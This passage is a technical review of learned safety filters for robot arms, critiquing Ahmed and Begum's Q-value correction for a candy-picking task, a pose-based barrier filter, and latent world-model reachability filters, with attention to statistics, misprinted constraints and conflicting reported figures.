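The search is limited by how far away the nearest action with Q ≥ 0 lies in the direction of the climb, not by how steep the slope is. Multiplying Q by 100 would make every slope 100 times steeper, but the search would visit exactly the same actions because each step has a fixed length. If the last row of the table reflects a real improvement, the hill-shaped loss must have changed Q so that the search finds acceptable actions closer to the policy's proposals.

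A recovery rate of 100% is also a reason for caution. No single correction can fix some failing states, such as when the gripper has already pushed the candy off the table. An exact Q^π is negative for every action in such a state, so the search should fail. Either the 200 states included no such states, or Q gave positive scores to actions that would not have helped.

Ahmed and Begum also compared their method with a classifier trained only to label individual steps as safe or unsafe. The classifier detected unsafe steps well, ranking a random unsafe step as riskier than a random safe one 98.7% of the time. But in the unsafe region, 97.4% of its gradients had a magnitude below 0.01, compared with 1.1% for their own Q. The same kind of gradient search recovered 6.9% of actions with the classifier and 100% with Q.

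According to the appendix, an action counted as recovered if an "oracle" gave it a positive score, and Ahmed and Begum describe that oracle as their own Q. Their method adjusts the action to increase Q until it is no longer negative, so the method is scored by the same function it optimizes. The classifier optimizes a different function, and its actions count as recovered only if Q is also positive. The figures of 6.9% and 100% are therefore weak evidence of how many runs each method would have saved.

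The same problem affects Ahmed and Begum's ensemble baseline, which replaced the proposal with the average action of five separately trained policies. They call this harmful because it lowered Q by 0.86 on average. Replaying the corrected actions in the simulated workspace and counting completed tasks would have been a more informative test for all these methods. Training the classifier with the hill-shaped loss would also help, since its flat gradients may come from the absence of that loss and have little to do with its labels.

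### What Nagumo's theorem contributes

On the project page, Ahmed and Begum call the search "a discrete Nagumo-tangentiality update". Nagumo's condition concerns the velocity of the robot's state at the boundary of a set. To check it, the filter would need the gradient of the score with respect to the state's 149 numbers and a model of how an action changes them, but the filter has no such model. It searches over actions before the arm moves, and a step that raises the score does not show that the state will move inward.

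Ahmed and Begum call the gradient a heuristic proxy for the direction of greater safety and acknowledge that they cannot enforce true tangency conditions without a model of the dynamics.

There is still a connection to the barrier programme. Suppose that the lowest margin lies in the future and that everything is smooth. Leaving out the discount, Q^π(s, a) is then the policy's safety value V^π at the next state f(s, a), and the chain rule gives

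∇ₐQ^π = (∂f/∂a)ᵀ · ∇V^π(s′), with s′ = f(s, a).

This is the direction in which a small change to the action most increases the value of the next state. The barrier programme corrects the command in the corresponding direction, B. An accurate Q would therefore capture how the action affects the motion without anyone having to write down f, but the recorded runs support this part of Q least.

The one-change result for an exact Q^π justifies the correction better. Any action that scores at least zero takes the robot to a state from which the policy can finish unaided. This argument doesn't depend on a gradient or a boundary, so it would equally justify a filter that tried random actions until one scored at least zero. The correction uses the gradient only to make the search faster.

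With a fitted Q, searching for high-scoring actions tends to find ones whose true value the network overestimates. Classification tests on recorded actions do not reveal this bias, because nobody selected those actions for their scores. Stopping at the first score of zero or more adds to the risk. Continuing to 0.23, the threshold for a 95% success rate in the earlier example, would take about six more steps at the average slope, more than half the steps the filter allows.

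### The sign of the pose-based constraint

The earlier pose-based filter uses a quadratic programme instead of gradient ascent. Ahmed and colleagues choose the command u closest to the policy's command u_π, subject to

∇h(x)·u ≤ α·h(x).

The command u sets the velocity of the gripper's pose x, so ∇h·u is the rate of change of h. The barrier condition requires ∇h·u ≥ −α·h, which limits how fast h may fall, whereas the constraint in the paper limits how fast h may rise.

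If a pose has one component, with h = 0.1, ∇h = 1 and α = 1, a command of u = −0.5 reduces h at 0.5 per second, so the gripper leaves the set after 0.2 seconds. The paper's constraint, u ≤ 0.1, allows this command, but the barrier condition, u ≥ −0.1, forbids it. The table compares the commands the two rules produce.

| h | Policy's command | Barrier condition | Constraint as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
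| 0.1 | −0.5 (outward) | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.5 (inward) | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Under the printed rule, the filter lets the arm leave the safe set at full speed, slows its return, and pushes it farther away once it is outside. The rule also contradicts the paper's version of Nagumo's condition, which requires ∇h·ẋ > 0 on the boundary.

A misprint is the most likely explanation. The constraint appears in the same form in the main text and the algorithm, but one missing minus sign would explain both, since the barrier condition is −∇h·u ≤ α·h. Ahmed and colleagues also write that α encourages recovery before the boundary, which fits the corrected version. Their success rates rose with the controller active, whereas the printed rule would probably have lowered them. Anyone reusing the method should still check the sign against the latest version of the paper or the code.

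Even the corrected programme has no solution when the target is outside the picture. The visibility score is exactly zero there, so small movements leave h at −c, where c is the positive threshold that the method needs. The gradient of h is therefore zero, and the constraint becomes 0·u ≥ α·c, which no command u can satisfy. If someone bumps the arm and the wrist camera loses sight of the candy, the filter can detect the problem but has no information about which way to turn.

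### When the search fails

Ahmed and Begum write that the program will "halt" after ten unsuccessful steps. This could mean that the arm stops or only that the search does, and they do not specify which command the arm then receives. According to the project page, the filter blocks the policy's action in extreme scenes, but the page does not specify what replaces it.

If the best action found so far has a negative score, it is still predicted to fail. It may be worth trying when the worst outcome is a missed candy, but if the score also covers harm, such as a broken glass, the filter should not send the action just because it scores slightly better than the others.

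Stopping is the obvious alternative, although Q cannot confirm that it is safe. If nothing in the scene moves, standing still leads back to the same state and the same failing proposal, so its score is

Q^π(s, stay) = min( h(s, stay), Q^π(s, π(s)) ) < 0.

Q measures whether the task will succeed, and waiting does not make success more likely. Engineers therefore need a separate check that stopping causes no harm. Stopping is usually safe when an empty gripper is above a table, but it is unsafe while the gripper is pouring hot water.

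Waiting also does not resolve the failure, because a deterministic policy that receives the same image proposes the same action and the search fails again. The arm could instead retreat upwards to a pose from the start of the demonstrations and take a new picture, from which the policy computes a new action chunk. This retreat needs only a model of the arm's own motion and a clear path. The filter can score the new chunk before the arm resumes, and a limit on the number of attempts prevents an endless loop.

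More demanding systems can switch to a fallback controller, as in the simplex architecture that *Data-driven Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems* describes. Building that controller usually requires a model that is reasonably accurate but simple enough to compute with. The paper's method needs only an approximate linear model and a limit on how sharply the unknown part of the motion can vary, and it learns the remaining error from data. That could suit a controller that keeps the arm off the table, but a slipping candy wrapper is much harder to treat as a small error in a linear model.

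As a last resort, a robot can hand control to a person. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) presents a system that trains several diffusion policies on the same needle-insertion task. When their outputs disagree, the system takes this as a sign that the scene is outside their training data and returns control to the surgeon. The simulated tests included a dropped needle, a moved camera and a moved phantom, the artificial tissue used for practice.

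Disagreement among the policies may not be a sufficient trigger for the handover on its own. In the candy task, Ahmed and Begum found that five versions of the policy often agreed on the same wrong action, and how much they disagreed distinguished safe from unsafe steps barely better than chance. A failed search is a useful second trigger because it can occur even when all the policies agree.

A demonstration by Ahmed and Begum reverses this division of control. A person steers the arm by remote control and pushes it out of the learned safe set. The filter then locks the control device and moves the arm back by itself. This is reasonable if the learned set is correct. But if Q is wrong because the scene is unfamiliar, the lock prevents the only participant who can see what is happening from intervening. The filter should therefore release the control device when its search fails.

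## What the robot trials establish

Ahmed and Begum tested the complete filter on a Franka arm and in the simulated twin. They used two tabletop tasks: candy picking, and pick-and-place, in which the arm also carries the candy to a bowl. They recorded 45 demonstrations of each. In the tests, they moved and turned the objects within the same limits as in the training runs, and started some runs from unusual arm positions. They ran each task 200 times in simulation and 50 times on the real arm with the filter, and the same number of times without it.

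| Task | Runs per condition | Success without filter | Success with filter | Steps without / with | Recoveries per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy picking, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% | 94 / 74 | 0.63 |
| Pick-and-place, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 93 / 77 | 0.70 |
| Candy picking, real | 50 | 25.0% | 100% | 92 / 78 | 0.80 |
| Pick-and-place, real | 50 | 20.0% | 100% | 95 / 81 | 0.85 |

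The networks went from the twin to the real arm without further training. Ahmed and Begum attribute the slightly higher number of recoveries on the real arm to sensor noise. They also call the filtered episodes more efficient because those episodes took fewer steps. But most unfiltered episodes failed, and a failing arm may keep moving until time runs out, so a fair comparison would use only the successful episodes from both conditions.

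### How much a perfect record supports

The difference between the two conditions is too large to be due to luck. A policy that succeeds in 12 or 13 of 50 runs probably has a true success rate between about 13% and 40%, and even at 40% it would essentially never succeed 50 times in a row.

The filtered system's true success rate could still be below 100%. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 runs is p⁵⁰. That chance falls to 2.5% at p = 0.929, so the exact two-sided 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from 92.9% to 100%. After n successes in n runs, the lower limit is

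0.025^(1/n).

This gives 98.2% for 200 runs and 83.2% for 20 runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the 20-run case as its example. The real trials had 50 runs per task, so they are compatible with a failure rate of about one in 14 on each task. Ahmed and Begum want an assurance that would cover picking up medication, and 50 runs are too few to establish one.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous operation can make robot trials resemble one another. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol with the same numbers of runs, 50 real and 200 simulated, that also blinds the trials and randomizes the order of the policies. Ahmed and Begum report neither precaution, so the person placing the candy may have known whether the filter was on. The same survey points out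 that a claim about new objects depends on how many objects the researchers tested, however often they repeated each trial. Fifty runs with a red candy on one table are therefore good evidence about that setup, but not about new objects.

Adding the 200 simulated runs to the 50 real ones would not give a valid tighter limit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses the separate statistical problem of using many simulated runs to sharpen an estimate from a few real ones while keeping it valid. Here the twin also produced the filter's training data, and because it does not model friction, it cannot show whether the candy would have stayed between the fingers.

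If anything, the real results are surprisingly good, because the twin had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures, and a filter trained in it should tend to pass the actions that led to them. If all of the roughly 78 failures in the unfiltered real runs over both tasks were grasp failures, the twin would have predicted success for about six. At six undetected failures per 100 runs, the chance of seeing none in the 100 filtered runs is 0.2%, and at three per 100 it is 5%. The filter may have kept the arm away from marginal grasps, or the 8% may come from other trials. Ahmed and Begum do not say how many grasp failures the 8% is based on.

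### Episodes without a correction

The recovery counts suggest that the two conditions may not have been well matched. In simulated candy picking, the filter averaged 0.63 recoveries per episode, or about 126 in 200 episodes, so at least 74 episodes had none. In those episodes the filter passed every action unchanged, and the policy finished the task alone. The unaided policy therefore succeeded in at least 37% of episodes, compared with 20% in the unfiltered condition. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

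The true gap is probably larger, because some episodes must have had two or more recoveries, which leaves more episodes with none. If no episode had more than two, the reported mean and standard deviation imply that about half had none. On the real arm, the simple calculation gives at least 10 of 50 candy episodes without a recovery, which is consistent with the unfiltered rate of 25%.

One explanation is that the recovery count leaves out some corrections. Another is that the filtered runs had easier starting positions. Ahmed and Begum do not report whether both conditions used the same starts. In its trials of a collision filter, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) avoids this problem by running every configuration on the same episodes with the same random seed for the policy. Researchers can then check directly whether an episode without a correction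 also succeeds when the filter is off.

### Detecting failures

Ahmed and Begum compared four scores on 480 recorded candy-picking episodes. They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random safe case above a random unsafe one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | AUROC, single steps | AUROC, whole episodes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
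| Disagreement among five policies | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15 ms |
| Classifier trained on single steps | 0.987 | 0.989 | about 3 ms |
| Margin h alone | 0.999 | 0.999 | about 1 ms |
| Safety value Q | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2.8 ms |

The trial in the first row tested the popular idea that a policy's uncertainty reveals its mistakes. Ahmed and Begum trained the same policy five times, with different random starting weights and a different data order each time, and used the variance of the five proposed actions as a warning signal. It performed barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the policies agreeing on the same wrong action, which is plausible because all five learned from the same demonstrations and could share the same gaps. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) also treats such failures as a separate category, in which a policy "confidently and consistently" takes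 actions that do not solve the task. Its monitor, Sentinel, detects them with a vision-language model and uses action statistics only for erratic behaviour.

An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove this explanation, since it would also result if the five policies disagreed just as much during successful runs, for example because the candy can be approached in several ways. The variance in each group would distinguish the two cases, but Ahmed and Begum report only the ranking.

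The other three scores look nearly perfect, but the test may have been easy because its episodes may also have been used for training. Ahmed and Begum call the 480 test episodes their existing dataset, and they collected roughly 500 runs to train Q. Their other detection results come from 270 runs, 118 of them failures, which may be the ones that trained WeightNet, as noted earlier, though the project page calls these runs held-out and the paper describes one set of results that way. Testing on new runs recorded after training would settle whether the scores hold on unseen data.

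The margin h also has a suspiciously high AUROC, 0.999, for a score that does not look ahead. If every step in a run that later failed were labeled unsafe, h should miss many early steps, before anything looks wrong. The result suggests that the step labels follow h closely, in which case the test mostly compares h with itself.

Ahmed and Begum therefore also examined "deceptive" states, where h is positive but the episode later fails. They report a Cohen's d (the difference between the safe and unsafe group means divided by their standard deviation) of 0.93 for Q and 0.29 for h. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.58. Q therefore adds foresight, but in the states where foresight matters most, it would still misrank about one in four pairs of safe and unsafe cases.

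### Figures that disagree

Several of the published detection figures conflict with one another.

| Quantity | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before failure | 410 ms, main text | 23 ms, appendix |
| Unsafe steps passed as safe | 0.84% | 0 of 18,844 |
| AUROC of Q for single steps | 0.993, paper | 0.962, project page |
| AUROC of equal weights for whole runs | 0.935, paper | 0.437, project page |

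The warning time matters most for recovery. At 20 commands a second, 410 milliseconds leaves about eight commands, or two action chunks, to change course. A warning of 23 milliseconds is shorter than one control cycle, so the filter might get only one chance to correct the action. The project page lists 23 milliseconds in a column headed "latency", next to 15 milliseconds for a simpler version, so the figure may be a computing time mislabelled as a warning time. However, the page also describes it as the average time before failure.

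In the last row, the project page seems to list 43.7% in the wrong column, since the paper gives it as the accuracy of equal weights. The two false-safe figures are harder to reconcile. One missed failure among the 118 failed runs would be 0.85%, close to the paper's 0.84%, so the paper may be presenting a rate for whole runs as a rate for steps.

Ahmed and Begum also report an expected calibration error of 0.37, which they call reasonable. This error is the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, and 0.37 is large on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Q is not a probability, so the result depends on how they converted it into one, which they do not explain. A poorly calibrated score can still rank cases well, but an engineer could not read a failure probability from it.

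Two of the success rates do not give whole numbers of successes, since 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5 and 23.3% of 200 runs is 46.6. Some unfiltered conditions may have had fewer runs than the table lists, because seven successes in 30 runs would give 23.3% and five in 20 would give 25%. The rates could also be averages over several batches. Neither explanation would change the main result, because the gap between 25% and 100% is so wide.

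There is also some doubt about which policy Ahmed and Begum tested. The main text describes a policy that uses 128 image features and outputs actions with eight components. The appendix describes one that encodes a cloud of 8,192 points in 64 numbers and outputs actions with seven components. Anyone repeating the trials would need to know which description applies.

### From missed steps to failed episodes

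If the false-safe rate of 0.84% applies to steps, it is the share of unsafe steps that the filter passes, and it does not determine how often an episode fails.

Consider an episode that contains eight unsafe steps, the number in a warning of 410 milliseconds. If a single missed step is enough to ruin the run, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0084)⁸ ≈ 6.5%.

If one correction at any of the eight steps is enough to save the episode, the filter fails only when it misses all eight. If misses were independent, the chance of this would be 0.0084⁸, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. They are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive images look almost the same. If Q is wrong at either all the steps of an episode or none of them, 0.84% of such episodes fail. A miss rate of 0.84% per step is compatible with all three results.

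A correct alarm does not guarantee a successful correction either. The detection rate also leaves out the filter's tendency to pick overrated actions when it searches for high scores. Only complete runs with the filter active include all these effects, so the success rates in the first table are better evidence of reliability than any detection rate.

### Trials of the pose-based filter

Ahmed and colleagues tested their earlier filter on Diffusion Policy and Crossway Diffusion Policy, a variant with an additional self-supervised training signal. The simulated task was to lift an object, and the real task was the candy-and-bin task described earlier. In the cluttered versions, the simulated scene contained a second object of the same shape but a different colour, and the real table held three extra candies. The next table gives success rates for the largest batches, which had 120 simulated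 runs and 50 real runs.

| Setting | Policy | Clean, alone | Clean, with recovery | Cluttered, alone | Cluttered, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Crossway | 92% | 100% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated | Diffusion | 68% | 99% | 80% | 92% |
| Real | Crossway | 60% | 87% | 59% | 84% |
| Real | Diffusion | 70% | 85% | 68% | 86% |

The next runs had an unfamiliar starting position and a push to the arm partway through, new distractor objects, or all of these. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 42% to 58% of these runs without recovery and 79% to 84% with it. In simulation, they succeeded in 35% to 83% without recovery and 78% to 99% with it.

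Recovery improved the success rate in every comparison, with or without disturbances, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual comparisons are weaker evidence. If recovery had no effect, a difference between 70% and 85% with 50 runs each would still arise about 7% of the time. *Physical AI* estimates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per policy.

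The paper's text overstates some of these results. According to the text, both policies stay above 86% in simulated clutter for every batch size, but the paper's table lists 78% to 80% for Crossway with recovery. A second table lists 86% for the same condition. The text also puts both policies above 84% in all the real settings, but the table has values as low as 82%. About half of the 24 real success rates in the main table do not match a whole number of successful runs. For example, 87% of 50 runs is 43.5.

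Diffusion Policy's success rate in the clean simulation also varied, from 40% in the 60-run batch to 70% in the 100-run batch. The smaller batch cannot be part of the larger one, because the other 40 runs would then have to contain 46 successes. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so either the conditions changed between batches or one of the figures is wrong. The other comparisons don't depend on this success rate.

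### Where the extra successes came from

A filter can raise a policy's success rate by preventing mistakes or by adding task skill that the policy lacks. Ahmed and Begum define safety as task success, so their trials cannot distinguish between these two effects.

The policy learned only from the demonstrations, which did not include the displacements used in the test. The filter learned from about 500 additional runs with the same range of displacements as the test, so part of the gain may come from more relevant training data.

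The filter's training also used the objects' positions and a list of good grasps. Because only the graspability score depends directly on the proposed action, training may have made Q higher for movements towards a good grasp. Adjusting actions to increase Q would then correct the policy's aim, much as a conventional grasping program would. This would be useful, but better described as help with grasping than as keeping the robot in an invariant set.

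The pose-based trials support a similar conclusion. In the clean simulation, which matched the training conditions, recovery raised Diffusion Policy from 68% to 99%. There was no unusual disturbance, so the controller must have been correcting the policy's ordinary errors. Its visibility score rewards keeping the target in view, which can also help with the task by keeping the gripper near the target.

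That filter had no information about grasps. On the real robot, its success rate stayed between 79% and 87% in every condition, while the unfiltered rates ranged from 42% to 70%. Recovery may have fixed most positioning errors but left a fairly constant number of failed grasps, which would explain this pattern. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that modelling grasps could improve performance. The later filter added a grasp score and reached 100% success, but the policy and the task had also changed, so this is only suggestive evidence that the score helped.

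A controlled experiment could find the cause. It would run four systems from the same starting positions:

- the original policy alone;
- the original policy with the filter;
- a policy retrained on the demonstrations and the successful simulated runs, without a filter;
- a simple program that uses the tracked object positions and moves the gripper to the nearest good grasp on the same list.

The additional data would be enough to explain the filtered policy's results if the retrained policy performed as well, and object positions and grasp geometry would be enough if the grasping program did. If the filtered policy beat both, there would be stronger evidence that the filter adds a distinct benefit. Researchers should also count drops, collisions and grasps of the wrong candy in every run, including successful ones.

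*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) is an example of such reporting. It tests a filter that has an exact simulator and reports safety and task success separately, with 95% intervals, along with the number of episodes the filter made safe and the number it made unsafe. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, and the filter made at most seven episodes unsafe in each. The paper also tests the filter with errors added to the object positions it reads. The same test on the candy arm would show how much that arm's gain depends on accurate tracking.

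If the candy filter mainly supplies grasping skill that the policy lacks, it would add much less to a better policy like π0.5, which already coped with larger displacements in the RoboLab tests.

### Stated limits and outside checks

Ahmed and Begum acknowledge several of these limits. They restrict their claim to deterministic policies and to the displacements covered by the twin, and they say that the learned set cannot adapt to new kinds of disturbance. They tested only two tabletop tasks, with rigid objects and few distractors. They believe the bottleneck is data coverage, not the method. The trials are consistent with that view, but confirming it would require tests on other tasks.

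Their wording has also become more careful. The abstract on the conference website describes a set from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", while the paper says that the policy "empirically succeeds" there, which fits the evidence. The project page reports success on every "recoverable" episode when somebody pushed the real arm off course, but it does not explain how they decided which episodes were recoverable. If they excluded episodes after seeing them fail, the score would have to be perfect.

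Ahmed and Begum compared the three alternative scores on recorded data but did not use them to control the robot in the reported trials. The 100% success rate can therefore be compared only with the unfiltered policy's. They leave to future work comparisons with Sentinel-style detectors and with latent safety filters, which compute a safe set inside a learned model of the robot's world.

No one appears to have independently replicated either filter's trials. The project page for the candy filter has videos but no link to code, and no public repository seems to exist. Other groups do release their code. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), for example, comes with code for its failure detector and instructions for generating the test runs. Releasing the candy filter's trained networks and recorded runs would be enough to let others check whether the detection tests used training data. Repeating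 the success rates would require a new twin, because the filter's score is specific to one policy and one table.

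## Safe sets computed in a learned world model

The candy filter's score describes one policy, so a new policy needs new trial runs. Engineers can reduce this dependence by learning a model of how the scene responds to any action and computing the safe set from that model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for a Franka arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling the sweets. Spilled sweets are easy to see in an image, even though the motion of a soft bag full of them is hard to describe with equations.

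### From images to a safe set

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. Its encoder turns camera images and readings of the robot's position into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Its transition model takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state, z′. Engineers train both on recordings of the robot, which can include successes, failures and random movements.

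To define failure, a person labels the recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns a margin function l(z) from the labels. The training loss is max(0, δ − l(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + l(z)) for a failed one. The loss is zero when safe images score at least δ and failed images score at most −δ.

The viability-kernel recursion for the safety value V then computes the safe set, using latent states instead of true states and the transition model instead of equations of motion.

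The latent state for the bag has 98,304 numbers per camera image, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning inside the world model. Starting from an encoded recorded image, a safety policy chooses actions and the transition model predicts their results. Researchers call these predictions imagined futures. Training fits V to the recursion and adjusts the safety policy to choose the actions with the highest V. The real arm does not move, so this stage causes no further spills.

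Unlike Ahmed and Begum's score, V assumes the best action at every later step, so a filter using V would accept the move from C to D in the five-state graph. The method therefore aims to find the largest control-invariant set, but in practice it can find only the states that its safety policy keeps safe, and only to the extent that the world model is correct.

To make the training converge, the method blends in the present margin:

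V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min( l(z), max over a of V(z′) ).

This discount, unlike Ahmed and Begum's, can change the sign of V. Suppose a spill is unavoidable in n steps, and the margin is +1 until the spill and −1 when it happens. The formula then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.995, which a later version of the filter uses, V is positive if the spill is more than 138 steps away.

At run time, the world model predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. The filter passes the action if the value V of that state exceeds a threshold and otherwise executes the safety policy's action. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues use 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for errors.

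### A car with a known answer

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car, because that problem can be solved almost exactly on a grid. The car drives at 1 m/s, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random steering, with camera images and the car's heading as input. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same learning method but gave it the car's true position and equations of motion.

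| Measure | Filter with images | Filter with the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states passed as safe | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states judged unsafe | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Starts from which the safety policy avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The first two rows are derived from the published shares of correct and incorrect classifications. The image-based filter was more cautious, and its safety policy was slightly worse at avoiding the obstacle. The exact solution could avoid the obstacle from all 250 starting points. Working from images reduced performance only slightly in this simple case, but the recordings covered nearly everything the car could do.

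When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter was overcautious and classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

The next simulated task was to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a simple collision rule would not have worked. The nominal policy had learned the task by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues ran each controller from 50 starting positions. Their comparison filter used a safety critic of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues developed, with two limits on the estimated risk.

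| Filter | Joint success | Block toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced topplings from 36% to 20% of runs and left no run unfinished. With 50 runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the filter had no effect. The critic's results show that a small change in a risk limit can make a large difference.

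For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained a diffusion policy that was likely to spill sweets from an open bag. In all 100 demonstrations, the demonstrator lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. The bag was open in the test, and the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. The filtered spills were also smaller. Three of the four involved a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85% of the bag's contents.

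With only 15 runs, the 4 spills are compatible with a true spill rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. The trial measured only spills, so it does not show how often the filtered arm still lifted the bag. A better policy, trained on safe grasps, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The filter also overrode a person who pulled the bag up too sharply while steering the arm by remote control.

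### Imagined safety where data are missing

The filter still prevented spills when Nakamura and colleagues used Skittles bags of other colours or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Errors in a learned world model can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a car that must avoid two regions. The training recordings never show the car entering one of the two. Given a sequence of actions that leads into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere, a kind of error called hallucination. Reinforcement learning makes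 the problem worse because it trains the safety policy to choose actions with high predicted values, so the policy can learn to rely on an escape that does not exist.

The latent state alone does not reveal the problem, because the false prediction looks like an ordinary, familiar scene. Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition, using both the state and the action. They train five small networks for the manipulation tasks, and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The uncertainty is

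u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same broad curve, u is zero, because they agree that the outcome is noisy. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, u is large.

The new margin is

min( l(z), κ·(u_max − u) ),

where κ is a positive constant and u_max a threshold. A transition with u above u_max counts as a failure, just as a toppled block does. The recursion then also rules out states from which the robot cannot avoid such transitions, and the safety policy learns to stay where the model has data.

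### Setting the uncertainty threshold

Nobody has a representative sample of everything the robot has never seen, so Seo and colleagues set u_max using familiar recordings that they kept out of training. They use conformal prediction, a method that turns ranked past scores into a limit with a known error rate. For a Jenga task, in which the arm pulls a block from a tower, they had 30 such recordings and proceeded as follows:

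1. Compute u at every step of each recording.
2. For each recording, find the value that 90% of its steps do not exceed.
3. Sort these 30 values and take the 28th smallest as u_max.

If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% probability that at least 90% of its steps will be below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues also point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the networks agree.

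The next table compares the original latent filter with the uncertainty-aware version.

| Test | Without filter | Latent filter | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states passed as safe | – | 30% | 5% |
| Car: safe from 181 difficult starts | – | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated blocks, reinforcement-learning policy: failures | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Simulated blocks, diffusion policy: failures | 44% | 51% | 15% |
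| Real Jenga, 50 replayed failures: tower collapses | 100% | 82% | 8% |

The car's world model was trained on 1,000 recordings in which the car avoided danger and only 50 in which it steered randomly. When Seo and colleagues increased the random recordings to 500, both filters reached 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states). Handling uncertainty therefore helps most when the data are sparse.

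The original latent filter made failures more common when it was used with the diffusion policy. Its world model had learned the block task from runs of a different policy. The recursion that computes the safe set does not refer to a nominal policy, but the set's accuracy still depends on which policy produced the recorded actions.

Avoiding failures also left more runs unfinished. With the reinforcement-learning policy, the uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures by 10 percentage points compared with the original filter, but joint success rose only from 68% to 72%. It intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original. The Jenga test could not measure whether filtering left more runs unfinished, because it replayed fixed command sequences that had already brought the tower down, with no policy trying to finish the task.

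Seo and colleagues propose that the robot halt and ask a human for help if even the safety policy's action exceeds the uncertainty threshold. They demonstrated this with images that differed strongly from the training data.

### Why a good alarm can steer badly

When V is low, these filters switch completely from the proposal to an action chosen only for safety. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a barrier rule and call the result LatentCBF. The filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

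Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·( V(z) − ε ).

Here Q(z, a) is the safety value after action a, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the safety value above ε that the action must preserve. For example, if V = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the action needs a Q of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.4325. A switching filter with the same ε would accept a Q of 0.05. The barrier rule therefore makes smaller corrections earlier, provided Q distinguishes good actions from slightly worse ones.

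A margin trained as a classifier does not provide that distinction. Suppose it assigns +1 to every image with the sweets in the bag and −1 to every spill. Without the discount, V is then +1 wherever a spill is still avoidable. Pulling the bag up gently and pulling it almost too hard both score +1, so the barrier rule treats them the same and acts only at the last moment, as a switch does. The step classifier that Ahmed and Begum tested had flat gradients, which is a similar weakness.

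The other problem is that the critic that estimates Q learns mostly from the current safety policy's actions. In the bag example, that policy may never grasp anything. At run time, however, the filter has to score actions close to the nominal policy's proposal, such as dragging the bag across the table, and these are rare in the critic's training data.

### The bound on the value function

Nakamura and colleagues analyse the problem with the margin by comparing Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_l be the constant of the margin and L_V that of V. Let L_f limit how much the motion can stretch differences, so that two states at distance d are at most L_f·d apart after the same action. Their theorem assumes a perfectly known state and deterministic motion. If γL_f < 1, then

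L_V ≤ L_l · max( 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) ).

The proof compares V at two states that are d apart. If the present margin determines the difference, V changes by at most L_l·d. If the future determines it, the change is at most

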